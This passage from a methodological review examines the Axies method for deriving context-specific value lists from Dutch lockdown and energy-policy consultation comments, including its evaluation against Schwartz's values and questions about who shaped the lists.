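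The software counts an opinion as covered once anyone in the group has seen it. This lets three annotators cover more of the corpus, but they mostly read different comments. Their lists may therefore differ because they read different material, not because they interpreted it differently. Usually nobody else checks an annotator's interpretation of a comment at this stage.

For values, however, the software uses only the annotator's own list, so one annotator's ideas about "fairness" don't affect which comments the others see. The published rule also never raises a distance after lowering it, so if an annotator adds a value and later deletes it, the opinions close to it stay at the back of the queue.

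### Naming values and deciding when to stop

Annotators look for the value behind a comment, even if the writer hasn't named it. For example, a writer who says somebody has to keep the economy going may care about economic prosperity without using that phrase.

When an annotator types a name for a value, the software suggests the five most similar words as keywords. Ordinary word models often place opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous" close together, since people use them in similar sentences, so the software uses a separate model adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. But people often express a value by complaining that it is missing. The keywords for "economic prosperity" include "unemployment", "poverty" and "bankruptcy", which a tool that looks for synonyms is unlikely to suggest. The annotators probably took them from the comments.

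A chart with one bar for each opinion read helps annotators decide when to stop. A bar's length shows the distance recorded when the software chose that opinion, and its colour shows whether the annotator added or changed anything. Each bar is no longer than the one before, and the bars shrink as the remaining opinions become more like those already covered. A long run of opinions that led to no additions or changes suggests saturation, the point at which further reading adds nothing new. Annotators can also ask for the unread opinions most similar to one of their values, which helps them sharpen a vague one.

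On average, annotators listed about 11 values in 69 minutes on the lockdown corpus and about 13 in 68 minutes on the energy corpus. Individual results varied widely. On the energy corpus, one annotator stopped after 50 minutes with 6 values, while another listed 19 in an hour. An annotator who thinks in broad categories will reach saturation sooner, because most comments fit a value already on the list. Saturation therefore shows that a particular annotator has stopped finding new values, though the corpus may contain more.

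The group also stops long before reading every opinion. If each annotator reads two opinions a minute, three annotators would together read just over 400. That is 13 per cent of the energy corpus but 0.7 per cent of the lockdown corpus, so the order in which the software presents the opinions matters a great deal.

### Merging three lists into one

The three annotators then pool their values and work through them together. A pool of 35 values contains 595 pairs, too many to discuss. The software therefore compares the values' vectors and presents the most similar pair first. The annotators are more likely to merge such a pair, and each merger leaves fewer pairs to consider. Going from 35 values to 34, for example, removes 34 pairs.

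The people who wrote the two values explain them to the others, and can call up the comments that prompted them. The group then has three options:

- **Merge** the values, under one of the existing names or a new one.
- **Reword** one or both, if they are different but the names or keywords don't make this clear.
- **Keep** both as they are, in which case the software doesn't suggest that pair again.

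Six researchers who worked on values-related topics tested the procedure in two groups of three. Each group made one list for the lockdown and one for energy policy.

| Context and group | Values on the three individual lists | Values before merging | Values after merging | Minutes spent merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, group 1 | 8, 13 and 14 | 35 | 11 | 105 |
| Lockdown, group 2 | 8, 11 and 13 | 32 | 9 | 115 |
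| Energy, group 1 | 8, 14 and 18 | 40 | 14 | 110 |
| Energy, group 2 | 6, 12 and 19 | 37 | 13 | 120 |

Every final list is shorter than the longest individual list that went into it, so the groups must have done more than remove duplicates. At least one member of each group gave up distinctions that they had drawn alone. The instructions in the 2021 paper were to merge values that are "conceptually identical". Liscio's thesis changes this to "conceptually similar", which fits the list lengths better. A group that merges similar values decides how detailed the list will be, which the comments alone don't determine.

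The suggested pairs were not always useful. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) report in *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values* that annotators often looked at a pair and did nothing, and sometimes chose pairs themselves. The researchers suggest reducing the influence of the keywords. In the formula above, the name of a value with 20 keywords is only one of 21 vectors in the sum. Group 1's "control" and "safety" share keywords such as "distance" and "tests", so the software may well rate them as similar, even though "control" means having and respecting rules and "safety" means staying healthy. One remedy would be to average the keyword vectors first and then give the name half the total weight.

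Once a group is satisfied with its list, it checks each value against Schwartz's criteria for values, except his requirement that they hold across situations. Finally, it writes the defining goal for each value. Because the group does this last, it writes 11 goals instead of 35, but it also decides which values to merge before it has defined any of them.

### The four lists

| Context and group | Values |
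|---|---|
| Lockdown, group 1 | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being |
| Lockdown, group 2 | Acceptance of misbehavior, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy, group 1 | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability |
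| Energy, group 2 | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organizational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

*What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) reports eleven values in group 1's lockdown list, but its overview names only ten. The full list in Liscio's thesis includes the missing value, "being social", which means having contact with friends, neighbours and acquaintances.

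Neither lockdown list includes solidarity, although many respondents had cited it as a reason not to give the northern provinces special treatment. Two definitions partly cover this concern. Group 1 defined "fairness" as measures that apply to everyone, without discriminating by age or region in particular, and group 2 defined "equality" as the same treatment for all and acting for the common good. But a person can value solidarity without objecting to unequal treatment. For example, a resident of the north might accept unequal rules as fair, given the low number of infections there, and still want to wait for the rest of the country. Asking this person to weigh "fairness" in a survey would not capture their reason for wanting to wait.

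The energy lists contain distinctions that a general list lacks. Group 1 defined "landscape preservation" as leaving the landscape untouched, and separately defined "sustainability" as having policies that increase renewable energy. Its list can therefore describe a dispute over wind turbines in which both sides care about nature. Group 2 listed "nature and landscape" but had no separate value for renewable energy or the climate.

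Some entries are hard to recognise as values. Group 2 defined "inevitability" as realising that people must act even when they would prefer not to, and "acceptance of misbehavior" as accepting that some people might not follow the rules. These are beliefs about the situation, and someone could hold either one while pursuing almost any aim. The final check against Schwartz's account should have excluded them. Each group went through the procedure only once, and Liscio and colleagues suggest that in practice a group could repeat it after getting feedback on its first list.

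The people who designed the consultation also influenced the lists, because the options they wrote affected what residents commented on. Group 2's energy values include "organizational leadership", "initiative" and "free market economy", which closely match three of those options: the municipality takes the lead, residents do it themselves, and the market decides. Residents had to explain how they divided their points among the options, so they wrote about who should be in charge. A survey about where to put wind turbines might have produced more comments about noise, views and wildlife.

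Súdwest-Fryslân also drew up its own list from the same consultation. A citizens' forum used the results to recommend guiding principles to the municipal council, according to *Richtinggevende principes energiebeleid gemeente Súdwest-Fryslân* (2020), a document from VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. The principles were to preserve residents' happiness, give local communities more power to decide, work together, share costs and benefits fairly, and look to the future. The council adopted the advice in full in September 2020, according to VNG's *De RES in Súdwest-Fryslân* (2021).

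Community and fairness also appear on both groups' energy lists, but happiness appears on neither. The forum had no principle about the landscape. It had reason to leave things out because it wanted a few principles to guide difficult decisions, whereas the annotators were trying to cover everything at stake.

### Why the list shows range and not frequency

Farthest-first selection favours unusual opinions because it picks the comments that differ most from those already covered, regardless of how many people wrote similar ones. An annotator may therefore see one comment from an eccentric and another that represents thousands, without knowing which is which. The merging stage doesn't correct this, because the group doesn't count how many comments support each value.

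This mostly helps identification. Suppose one in every 1,000 lockdown opinions expresses a certain value, or about 60 in the whole corpus. A group that read 400 opinions at random would miss all 60 about two times in three (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). If those 60 have distinctive vectors, farthest-first selection should find one early. Including a rare value also does less harm than omitting it, because it can still receive a low weight in a later survey.

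The benefit depends on whether the software can distinguish comments that express different values. In the lockdown consultation, some respondents defended nursing-home visits because of loneliness, and others because they saw family visits as a right. Their comments probably share many words. If the model places them close together because of the shared topic, an annotator who has read about loneliness may never see the argument about rights.

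The rule can also favour comments that lie far from the others for reasons unrelated to values, such as jokes, complaints about the survey or badly translated idioms. Annotators can skip these comments, but they still lose time reading them.

The finished list is therefore a poor summary of public opinion. A minister who saw "enjoyment" beside "safety" on group 1's lockdown list could not conclude that similar numbers of people had mentioned them. Mouter and colleagues' own analysis of the explanations is a better guide to this, because it included a count of how many respondents made each argument. A group could combine the two approaches by using Axies to build the list and then counting how often each value occurs in a random sample.

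### What the software adds

Liscio and colleagues left testing Axies without its software aids to future work, so it is unclear how much the lists depend on farthest-first selection and the suggested pairs, and how much on three people reading comments for an hour and talking for two. A simple test would be to give groups the same corpus and the same amount of time, show half of them opinions in random order and the other half in farthest-first order, and compare the values they find. Each half would need several groups because individual annotators differ so much.

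The sentence model is also dated. Liscio and colleagues used bert-base-nli-mean-tokens, a 768-dimensional version of Sentence-BERT. A team starting today would more likely choose a multilingual embedding model built on a large language model. Such a model could compare the original Dutch comments, so translation errors would no longer affect which opinions annotators are shown. Annotators who can't read Dutch would still need a translation. Some newer models also accept an instruction along with the text, so the team could tell the model to compare people's reasons instead of their topics.

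The formula and the selection rule could stay the same, since they only need a vector for each text. With a better model, the rule would still favour unusual opinions, but more of them might be unusual because of the values they express. Before recruiting any annotators, the team could test this on comments about nursing-home visits that people have already sorted by argument, and see whether the new vectors separate arguments about loneliness from arguments about rights better than the old ones do.

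## Do these lists work better than a universal one?

In 2022, Liscio and colleagues compared the four Axies lists with Schwartz's ten values. They asked whether the Axies values would be more useful to a policymaker, whether ordinary readers would understand them, and whether those readers could recognise them in other people's comments. They also asked whether another group of annotators would have produced the same list, but the evidence on this is much weaker.

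### The people and their tasks

Eighty people took part. Six were the annotators who built the lists. Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy, whom the paper calls policy experts, rated how useful each value would be for a decision. The other 72 were crowd workers on Prolific, a platform where people do small paid tasks online.

Each worker saw one list and one context. They rated how clear each value was and how easy it was to tell pairs of values apart, then read 20 to 30 comments from the consultation and marked the values each comment expressed, which could be several or none. For each context, the researchers drew 100 comments at random, and three workers labelled every comment with each list.

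The task included four attention checks. In one, workers compared a value with itself, so an attentive worker would say the two were impossible to tell apart. In another, the researchers inserted an invented comment such as "Safety comes above all" and checked whether the worker labelled it with safety. Of the 115 workers who finished, 72 passed enough checks for their answers to count.

Liscio and colleagues recruited these workers in two rounds. For their 2021 paper, they kept 52 of 89 workers, all of whom used an Axies list. The 2022 comparison adds 20 others to those 52, all of whom used Schwartz's list. The researchers therefore did not randomly assign workers to a local or a universal list. The totals also imply that they kept 58 per cent of the first group and 77 per cent of the second. Both groups had to pass the same checks, so the difference need not have favoured either kind of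 list, but people recruited at different times can differ in ways that such checks miss.

### Would the values help a policymaker?

The two graduate students each spent three hours rating all 57 values, the 47 from Axies and Schwartz's ten, in random order. They imagined being policymakers and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help them decide. They did this once for the lockdown and once for energy policy. A value's score in each context is the average of the two students' ratings.

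To compare two lists, Liscio and colleagues used Cliff's delta, which pairs every value on one list with every value on the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first list's value scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. Suppose two energy values score 4 and 5, and two of Schwartz's score 3 and 4. The energy value scores higher in three of the four pairs and ties in the other, so delta is 0.75. A delta of 1 means that the first list's value scores higher in every pair, and 0 means that neither list has an advantage. Under the paper's thresholds, a delta of 0.474 or more is large.

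| Context | Higher-scoring list | Compared with | Cliff's delta | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Lockdown lists | Energy lists | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| Lockdown | Lockdown lists | Schwartz | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Lockdown | Schwartz | Energy lists | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Energy | Energy lists | Lockdown lists | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| Energy | Energy lists | Schwartz | 0.92 | 0.001 |
| Energy | Lockdown lists | Schwartz | 0.07 | 0.74 |

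The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lists were equally useful. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Each pair of local lists clearly beat Schwartz's in its own context. The advantage was greater for energy, probably because a lockdown affects so much of life that general values such as security and benevolence are relevant to it.

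The lists did not transfer well to the other topic. The lockdown lists were about as useful as Schwartz's for energy decisions. The energy lists scored lower than Schwartz's for lockdown decisions, although that difference could be due to chance. A ministry that borrowed a list from an unrelated consultation would have no reason to expect it to work better than the universal one.

These results all depend on ratings by two people. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.68, where 1 means identical scores and a value near 0 means unrelated scores. It rose to 0.74 after they had a discussion and a chance to change their ratings. According to Liscio, they discussed only the two values on which they were more than two points apart. Their agreement on the Axies values rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but on Schwartz's values it stayed at 0.51. They may have found it harder to judge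 what a policymaker would do with a preference for "stimulation" or "achievement". However, the statistic also tends to be lower when all the scores are close together, so they may not have disagreed by more points on Schwartz's values.

The p-values treat the values as the sample, so they don't account for the small number of raters. They indicate whether the pattern would hold for more values of the same kind, but not whether two other raters would have seen it.

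The raters did not know which list a value came from, but they could often have guessed. Group 2's definition of "economic security" mentions the pandemic, and group 1's definition of "regional benefits" names the part of Friesland where the consultation took place. The two raters had also rated the 47 Axies values for the 2021 paper, so only Schwartz's ten values were new to them.

The two rounds provide a rough check on how stable the ratings are. In both, each list's scores differed greatly between its own context and the other one. The ratings of individual values were less stable. In 2021, "care" and "representation" scored below 3 in their own contexts. In 2022, "representation" did so again, along with "control", "technological innovation" and "equal opportunities", but "care" did not. The result for "control" is the strangest, because Group 1 defined it as having and respecting rules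 that stop the disease from spreading, yet it scored below 3 for the lockdown and above 3 for energy policy. The ratings are reliable enough to compare whole lists, but not to decide which values a designer should drop.

It is also unsurprising that values drawn from comments about energy are more relevant to energy than "hedonism" is. The local lists would have failed this test only if the method were badly flawed. Passing it shows that the annotators stayed on the subject, but their lists could still leave out something residents care about.

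### Are the values clear?

Workers rated how clear they found each value on a scale from 1 to 5, and Schwartz's list scored highest, with an average of 4.58. The lockdown lists averaged 4.47 and 4.34, and the energy lists 3.95 and 4.29. Schwartz's values were significantly clearer than the energy values (delta 0.74), but their lead over the lockdown values was not significant (delta 0.37). The lockdown comparison included only ten values from Schwartz and 20 from the lockdown lists, so it could easily miss a real difference and doesn't show that the lockdown lists were equally clear.

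Liscio and colleagues suggest that years of refinement have made Schwartz's definitions easier to understand. They also think workers living through the pandemic understood the lockdown values more easily than specialised ones such as "energy independence". Most of the local values were clear enough, with 38 of 47 averaging at least 4. Only "distrust" averaged below 3. Its name does not convey group 1's definition, which was the view that big players such as governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf.

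Unclear names matter because the next step is usually to ask people how important each value is to them. Someone who gives "distrust" a high weight could mean they distrust large companies or want a policy that reduces distrust. An annotator can correct such a name in a few minutes, but rewording can't fix a value that is clear and irrelevant. The clarity results therefore support testing a new list on outsiders before using it more than they support choosing Schwartz's.

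Workers also rated how easily they could tell two values on the same list apart. The lists did not differ significantly, although the average rating was below 3 out of 5 for 23 per cent of the energy pairs, compared with 14 per cent of the lockdown pairs and 11 per cent of Schwartz's. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle and expects neighbours to resemble each other, so some overlap is normal. Workers could barely tell conformity from tradition (1.67), but gave conformity and self-direction, which lie on opposite sides of the circle, a 5.

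### Can people recognise the values in comments?

The labelling task is closest to how a researcher or AI developer would use a list, because they must identify the values in a comment before they can count or weigh them. Workers applied the Axies values more often than Schwartz's, with a delta of 0.43 for the lockdown and 0.36 for energy. They also agreed more about which comments expressed the Axies values, with deltas of 0.43 and 0.39. The paper classes all four differences as medium, and all were significant.

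The appendix to Liscio's thesis treats each value as a separate yes-or-no label and gives its Fleiss' kappa and the number of comments labeled with it. For each list, the table shows the sum of the comment counts and the unweighted average of the kappas.

| Comments | List | Values on the list | Times a comment received a value | Average per value | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Group 1 | 11 | 238 | 21.6 | 0.13 |
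| Lockdown | Group 2 | 9 | 172 | 19.1 | 0.25 |
| Lockdown | Schwartz | 10 | 113 | 11.3 | 0.06 |
| Energy | Group 1 | 14 | 149 | 10.6 | 0.16 |
| Energy | Group 2 | 13 | 183 | 14.1 | 0.23 |
| Energy | Schwartz | 10 | 90 | 9.0 | 0.10 |

Every local list has a higher average kappa than Schwartz's in the same context, but all the averages are low. If each worker applies a value to 10 per cent of comments, a second worker who labels at random will apply it to 10 per cent of the comments the first worker gave it to. That share rises to about 15 per cent at a kappa of 0.06 and to about 33 per cent at 0.25, the best average in the table. So even with the best list, the second worker would usually not apply the value where the first one did.

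Agreement varied widely around these averages. For the Axies values, 21 of the 47 kappas reached about 0.2, the paper's threshold for "fair" agreement, compared with only two of the 20 kappas for Schwartz's values. The highest were 0.63 for both "economic security" and "landscape preservation", followed by 0.53 for "economic prosperity" and 0.51 for "mental health". Six Axies values had a negative kappa, including "autonomy" on group 1's lockdown list and "distributional justice" on its energy list.

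Liscio and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task, especially for untrained workers, and note that some values came up too rarely for a reliable kappa. Both explanations are plausible, but whatever the cause, one worker's label poorly predicts another's for the same comment. Counting values this way would therefore probably require trained annotators, more workers per comment or clearer definitions.

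### Other explanations for the advantage

A longer list could produce more labels even if its values were no better, because workers have more to choose from. That can't explain the lockdown result, since Group 2's list has nine values, one fewer than Schwartz's, and workers still used it about 50 per cent more. Length does account for much of the difference for energy. Group 1's list received 149 labels to Schwartz's 90, but it has 14 values to his ten, so the averages per value are closer, at 10.6 and 9.0. Length doesn't explain the better agreement as easily, because each kappa measures agreement on a single value.

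Another possible explanation, based on the kappas, is that many of the local values name a topic. Comments about money or the landscape contain obvious words that a worker can match to "economic security" or "landscape preservation" without working out why the writer cares. When a local value is as abstract as Schwartz's, the advantage mostly disappears. The two groups' versions of "autonomy" had kappas of −0.07 and 0.01 on the lockdown comments, while Schwartz's self-direction had 0.06. "Conformity" appears on both group 2's list and Schwartz's, with kappas of −0.02 and −0.06.

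The topical values are still useful. A council deciding where to put wind turbines needs to know which residents are worried about the landscape, and it helps if readers can find those comments reliably. But a label that follows the topic may misrepresent the writer. If someone writes that the landscape matters less than the climate, a hurried worker could still label the comment "landscape preservation".

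Being on topic may also have raised the context-specific values' usefulness scores. A policymaker would want to know citizens' preferences about "organizational leadership" because it closely matches one of the survey's options, so asking about it is close to asking which policy they want. Schwartz's values could not benefit in this way because he didn't write them with any policy in mind.

Liscio and colleagues compared against only one general list, and they acknowledge that the results might differ for others, such as those of Valdiney Gouveia, Geert Hofstede and Ronald Inglehart. They also used Schwartz's original ten values instead of his later 19, which separate the protection of nature from equality and tolerance and would probably have done better in the energy context.

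More importantly, Liscio and colleagues did not test the strongest alternative to Axies, a universal list adapted to the context. For example, Schwartz's "security" might become "a power supply that doesn't fail in a severe winter". Three people could adapt the list in an afternoon, without software or a corpus. The evaluation compared local values with general ones, each in its own wording, so we can't tell how much of any benefit came from reading residents' comments and how much from writing definitions that mention energy.

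The design also could not directly test the main argument for starting from comments, which is that the universal list has gaps. A worker who couldn't find a suitable value could only pick the nearest one or mark the comment as expressing no value. A third option, "expresses a value that is not on this list", would have been a simple way to count what each list missed.

### Would another group have found the same values?

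In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Liscio and colleagues write that Axies produces values "independent of the people applying the methodology". To test this, they used the workers' labels to compare the two groups' lists for each context. If workers label the same comments with a value from each list, the two values probably express a similar concern, even if their names differ.

They measured this with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of comments that received both values divided by the number that received at least one. A comment received a value if at least two of the three workers chose that value for it. For example, if comments 1, 2, 3 and 4 received "economic prosperity" and comments 3, 4 and 5 received "economic security", the two values share two of the five comments, so their similarity is 0.4. The measure runs from 0, for no shared comments, to 1, for exactly the same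 ones.

Every value on one group's list had a similarity above 0 with at least one value on the other group's list for the same context, so Liscio and colleagues concluded that no value was exclusive to one list. Some of the matches are convincing. For example, group 1's "planning for rainy days" and group 2's "technical reliability" have very different names, but both are about being prepared when the energy supply fails.

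However, a similarity above 0 requires only one shared comment, and values can share a comment by accident. The following rough calculation is not from the paper. Suppose that each value belongs to five of the 100 comments, chosen at random. The probability that two values share none is

(95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) × (92/97) × (91/96) ≈ 0.77

so they share at least one about 23 per cent of the time. A value on group 1's lockdown list has nine chances to find a match, because group 2's list has nine values. It fails every time with a probability of about 0.77⁹ ≈ 0.095, so it passes the test about 90 per cent of the time, even though the labels mean nothing.

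With so few comments per value, all 11 of group 1's values would pass by chance only about one time in three. But if each value belonged to ten comments, two values would share at least one comment 67 per cent of the time, and all 11 would almost certainly pass. Without a comparison with chance, it is hard to know how much the result means.

Because real labels are not random, the test is easier to pass. One comment often expresses several concerns. A person who wants cafés to reopen may mention both the owners' income and the pleasure of going out, so "economic prosperity" on one list will overlap with "pleasure" on the other, although they are different values. Workers also had to choose from the list they were given. If group 2 had overlooked a value that group 1 found, workers using group 2's list would have labeled those comments with the nearest value on it, and the missing value would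 still have had a match.

In the same paper, Liscio and colleagues measured the overlap between Schwartz's ten values and each of the four Axies lists, which makes 40 cases. In 39 of them, Schwartz's value had a similarity above 0 with at least one value on the Axies list. The exception was conformity, which matched nothing on group 2's energy list. By this standard, Schwartz's list is almost as consistent with the Axies lists as they are with each other. But Liscio and colleagues describe the overlap with Schwartz's values as low overall and negligible for several of them, so there they consider how large the similarity is, not just whether it is above 0. They should apply the same caution to the comparison between groups.

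In the energy context, Schwartz's values of self-direction and universalism each matched several Axies values, while stimulation and tradition matched almost nothing. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the local lists mainly subdivide the few general values that are relevant. If so, the annotators mostly refined parts of Schwartz's list and added little outside it, which would support adapting a universal list.

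### Comparing the lists directly

Reading the definitions side by side is less systematic than counting shared comments, but it shows where the groups differ. The closest matches for the lockdown are as follows.

| Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Economic prosperity | Economic security |
| Enjoyment | Pleasure |
| Fairness | Equality |
| Safety | Safety and health |
| Well-being | Mental health |
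| Being social, nuclear family | Belonging to a group |
| Control | Conformity |
| Care | No close match |
| Feasibility | No close match |
| No close match | Acceptance of misbehavior |

Two groups read mostly different comments from a corpus of nearly 60,000 and still agreed on most of the main concerns. This is better evidence of consistency than the overlap test.

The groups did not agree on everything, as only group 2 named conformity and "acceptance of misbehavior". Group 1's "control" is close to conformity, but it is about rules that prevent infection, whereas group 2 defined conformity as complying with the rules that the authorities impose. Someone who wears a mask because it works, but would ignore a pointless rule, could rate "control" highly and conformity low. Group 1's list has no counterpart to "acceptance of misbehavior" and may be better without one, since accepting misbehavior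 is hardly a value.

The energy lists differ more. Both include "community", but group 1 defined it as creation and ownership by the community, and group 2 as doing things together and taking care of each other. A resident who wants to own a share in a wind turbine but not to do things with the neighbours would score high on group 1's definition and low on group 2's. The groups also recorded opposite sides of the argument over the market. Group 2 listed "free market economy", while group 1 listed "distrust", whose keywords include "anti-market" and "not leave it to the market". Only group 1 had a value for increasing renewable energy, which was the policy's purpose.

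A council could have asked residents how much weight to give renewable energy if it used group 1's list, but not if it used group 2's. The choice of annotators could therefore change what the council learns, even if the lists agree on most points. All six annotators were researchers with similar backgrounds, so groups of more varied people might have differed more.

### Has anyone repeated the study?

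No independent team appears to have repeated the evaluation. Liscio's 2024 thesis presents the same experiments, without new groups of annotators. The closest to a replication is the second round of usefulness ratings, but it used the same two raters and the same Axies values.

Liscio and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They did not test the consistency results statistically, and they write that researchers must validate them again with better experiments. They also want more contexts, a more representative set of workers, and annotators and raters who differ more in education, age and country. They consider their findings on usefulness, clarity and labelling robust because they tested those statistically, but a statistical test can't make up for having only two raters or for a universal list that nobody adapted.

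Some of the missing work would be easy because Liscio and colleagues have published their data. Anyone could shuffle the workers' labels among the comments a few thousand times and see how often chance produces overlaps as strong as the real ones. To find out how much a list depends on who wrote it, researchers would need perhaps ten new groups working on the same corpus. They could then count how many groups found each value and put the most weight on those that nearly all the groups found.

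## Whose values does the list represent?

Many respondents in the lockdown consultation wrote about solidarity, but neither group of annotators listed it as a separate value. Officials, academics, the citizens who chose to take part, translation software and six young researchers all influenced the lists, so solidarity could have dropped out at more than one point.

### Who defined the context

Axies starts from a context that others have already defined. Mouter and colleagues began defining the lockdown context on 9 April 2020, in an online brainstorm with officials from the health and finance ministries and staff of the national public health institute. They then asked academics whether any important options were missing. Some academics were arguing publicly that the northern provinces could reopen first, so the researchers added that option. Ordinary citizens had no part in the design,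 apart from 80 people who tested a draft.

As in the energy consultation, the options affected which values people wrote about. Respondents raised solidarity mainly when they objected to the northern option. Without that option, they would probably have written far fewer comments about solidarity, even if they cared about it just as much. Another option would have lifted all restrictions for people with immunity, and 70 of the 600 respondents whose arguments the researchers counted objected that this would divide society.

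Defining the context also determines whose opinions the corpus contains. The Axies paper acknowledges that a corpus of residents' opinions may miss the values of healthcare providers, which it treats as a different stakeholder group and therefore a different context. Nurses and doctors could take part as residents, but the consultation mostly presented their work as a percentage showing the added pressure on the health system. Some respondents did think about staff; 12 of the 600, for example, wrote that visitors would help nursing-home staff by providing extra care and improving the atmosphere. A nurse might instead have worried about having to turn relatives away. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask healthcare workers about their jobs and build a separate corpus from the answers.

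### Who answered the consultation

The consultation's open version drew 26,293 volunteers, who made up 89 per cent of all participants. The other 3,358 completed the exercise as part of a panel matched to the population in age and gender, and the polling company Kantar Public paid them a small sum to take part.

Men and women took part in roughly the right proportions, but the two samples combined had too many highly educated people. The panel had too few middle-aged people, and the open version had too many. *Leaving the Smart Lock Down Together* (Mouter, Spruit and colleagues, 2020) reported to policymakers that the two samples also gave different advice.

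| Option | Recommended by the panel | Recommended in the open version |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen contact professions, such as hairdressing | 50% | 64% |
| Allow contact between close family in different households | 46% | 44% |
| Reopen other businesses, except hospitality | 42% | 51% |
| Let young people meet in small groups | 34% | 41% |
| Allow visitors in nursing homes | 29% | 33% |
| Reopen hospitality and entertainment | 20% | 33% |
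| Lift all restrictions for people with immunity | 17% | 9% |
| Lift all restrictions in the north | 8% | 5% |

Volunteers were keener than the panel to reopen most of the economy, and fewer of them advised against relaxing any measures (5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent). But the same three options ranked highest in both samples. When Mouter and colleagues gave highly educated participants less weight, to match their share of the population, the best overall package of measures stayed the same. The skewed sample therefore seems to have had little effect on the main recommendation.

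This is less reassuring for a list of values, because weighting can correct for a group that is too small but not for one that wrote no comments. Too many comments from one group do little harm, since Axies shows annotators unusual comments regardless of how many people wrote similar ones. *Representativity and inclusivity of Participatory Value Evaluation*, a study of the same consultation, describes a conflict between letting everyone take part and having a sample that matches the population. The open version is probably more useful for identifying values, since its 26,000 volunteers are more likely than the 3,358 panel members to include someone with a rare concern. The panel is a better guide to how much weight the population gives each value.

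Participants also wrote about other people's lives. Of those who recommended allowing visitors in nursing homes, 71 per cent expected no effect on their own lives. Much of the corpus's material on loneliness in nursing homes therefore probably comes from people who neither live in nor visit one. They may be right about what residents need, but a resident might care more about deciding who comes in. An annotator who reads that loneliness is worse than the virus usually can't tell whether the writer is a resident, a relative or a stranger.

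### Who interpreted the answers

The translation software sometimes narrowed a word's meaning slightly in ways the annotators couldn't see. For example, the Dutch word "veiligheid" can mean "safety", which in English suggests avoiding infection, or "security", which could also refer to a stable income or society. An annotator who reads only the English version doesn't know that the original word covers both.

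The annotators then decided which value lay behind each comment. Four were graduate students and two were postdoctoral researchers. Four had a background in computer science and two in technology and policy. All six lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old.

People of different ages disagreed about the lockdown. In Mouter and colleagues' statistical model, allowing visitors in nursing homes appealed most to people over 65 and least to those aged 19 to 25, who favoured reopening hospitality more than other age groups did. Young annotators may still have understood older people's comments, since they didn't have to agree with a comment to recognise the value in it, and group 2 did list "mental health", with "loneliness" as a keyword. But nobody over 35 was there to point out anything the group had misunderstood.

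Each group of three had one member with a policy background and two computer scientists. The published procedure has no rule for settling disagreements about whether to merge values, so the result may depend on who argues most persistently. The finished lists don't show whether an annotator recorded solidarity and later agreed to merge it into "fairness" or "equality", or whether all three read the comments about the north as demands for equal treatment from the start.

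The people who wrote the comments had no chance to correct either mistake. Liscio and colleagues themselves criticised Axies for this in 2023, writing that it involves stakeholders "only passively" while a small group of experts identifies the values. They called for a representative set of stakeholders to take an active part and for regular updates to the list. They also argued that stakeholders should consent to having their values inferred and be able to challenge the results.

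Active involvement has drawbacks, however. Methods that let stakeholders identify their own values usually involve few people, whereas Axies could draw on comments from thousands. Large online discussions often go badly without moderators, and it is hard to find enough of them. Liscio and colleagues also warn that people may misreport their values to influence the outcome. For example, a café owner who knows the list will guide the reopening plan has a reason to insist that "enjoyment" is a separate value.

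### Does an annotator's background change what they see?

The closest evidence concerns people who judge a language model's answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish annotation errors, such as misreading the instructions, from legitimate disagreement. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. They compare building such a dataset to conducting a survey, where choosing respondents too narrowly biases the result. But developers of major models have almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds since 2022, which makes this bias hard for outsiders to assess.

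These findings only partly apply to Axies, whose annotators interpret other people's values instead of expressing their own preferences. A direct test would be to give the same few hundred comments to several groups of annotators in their twenties and several groups over 65. If lists from different age groups differed more than lists from the same age group, the annotators' age, or something correlated with it, would be affecting which values they identify.

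### Three roles for annotators

Whether it matters that the annotators were so alike depends on their role. The philosopher Coyne developed three roles for annotators in RLHF, and they apply equally well to value lists.

In some projects, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the designers disagree with a label, they can overrule it. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose developers chose contractors partly for how closely the contractors' judgments matched their own.

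Annotators who provide evidence help the designers learn either a fact, such as whether a medical answer is correct, or what a community believes or prefers. Designers are free to ignore good evidence, but doing so is a mistake.

When annotators exercise authority, their decisions count because of who they are, even when no correct answer exists. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator lacks this authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the organisation that runs the system agrees to be bound by its decisions, at least to some extent.

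These roles require different ways of organising the work. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to a value list for the lockdown, using invented questions. It splits evidence into two rows because reading comments and surveying the population require different people.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask them | How to treat disagreement | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the ministry's judgment | People who judge as the ministry would | "Which values would the ministry see in this comment?" | As error; compare with the ministry's own labels | Use the majority's label; the ministry may overrule it |
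| Evidence about what writers value | People who understand the writers well | "Which values does this writer express?" | As a sign that someone is wrong or the comment is unclear | Usually use the majority's label |
| Evidence about what the population values | A sample that matches the population | "Which of these values matter to you?" | As a real difference between people | Keep the percentages |
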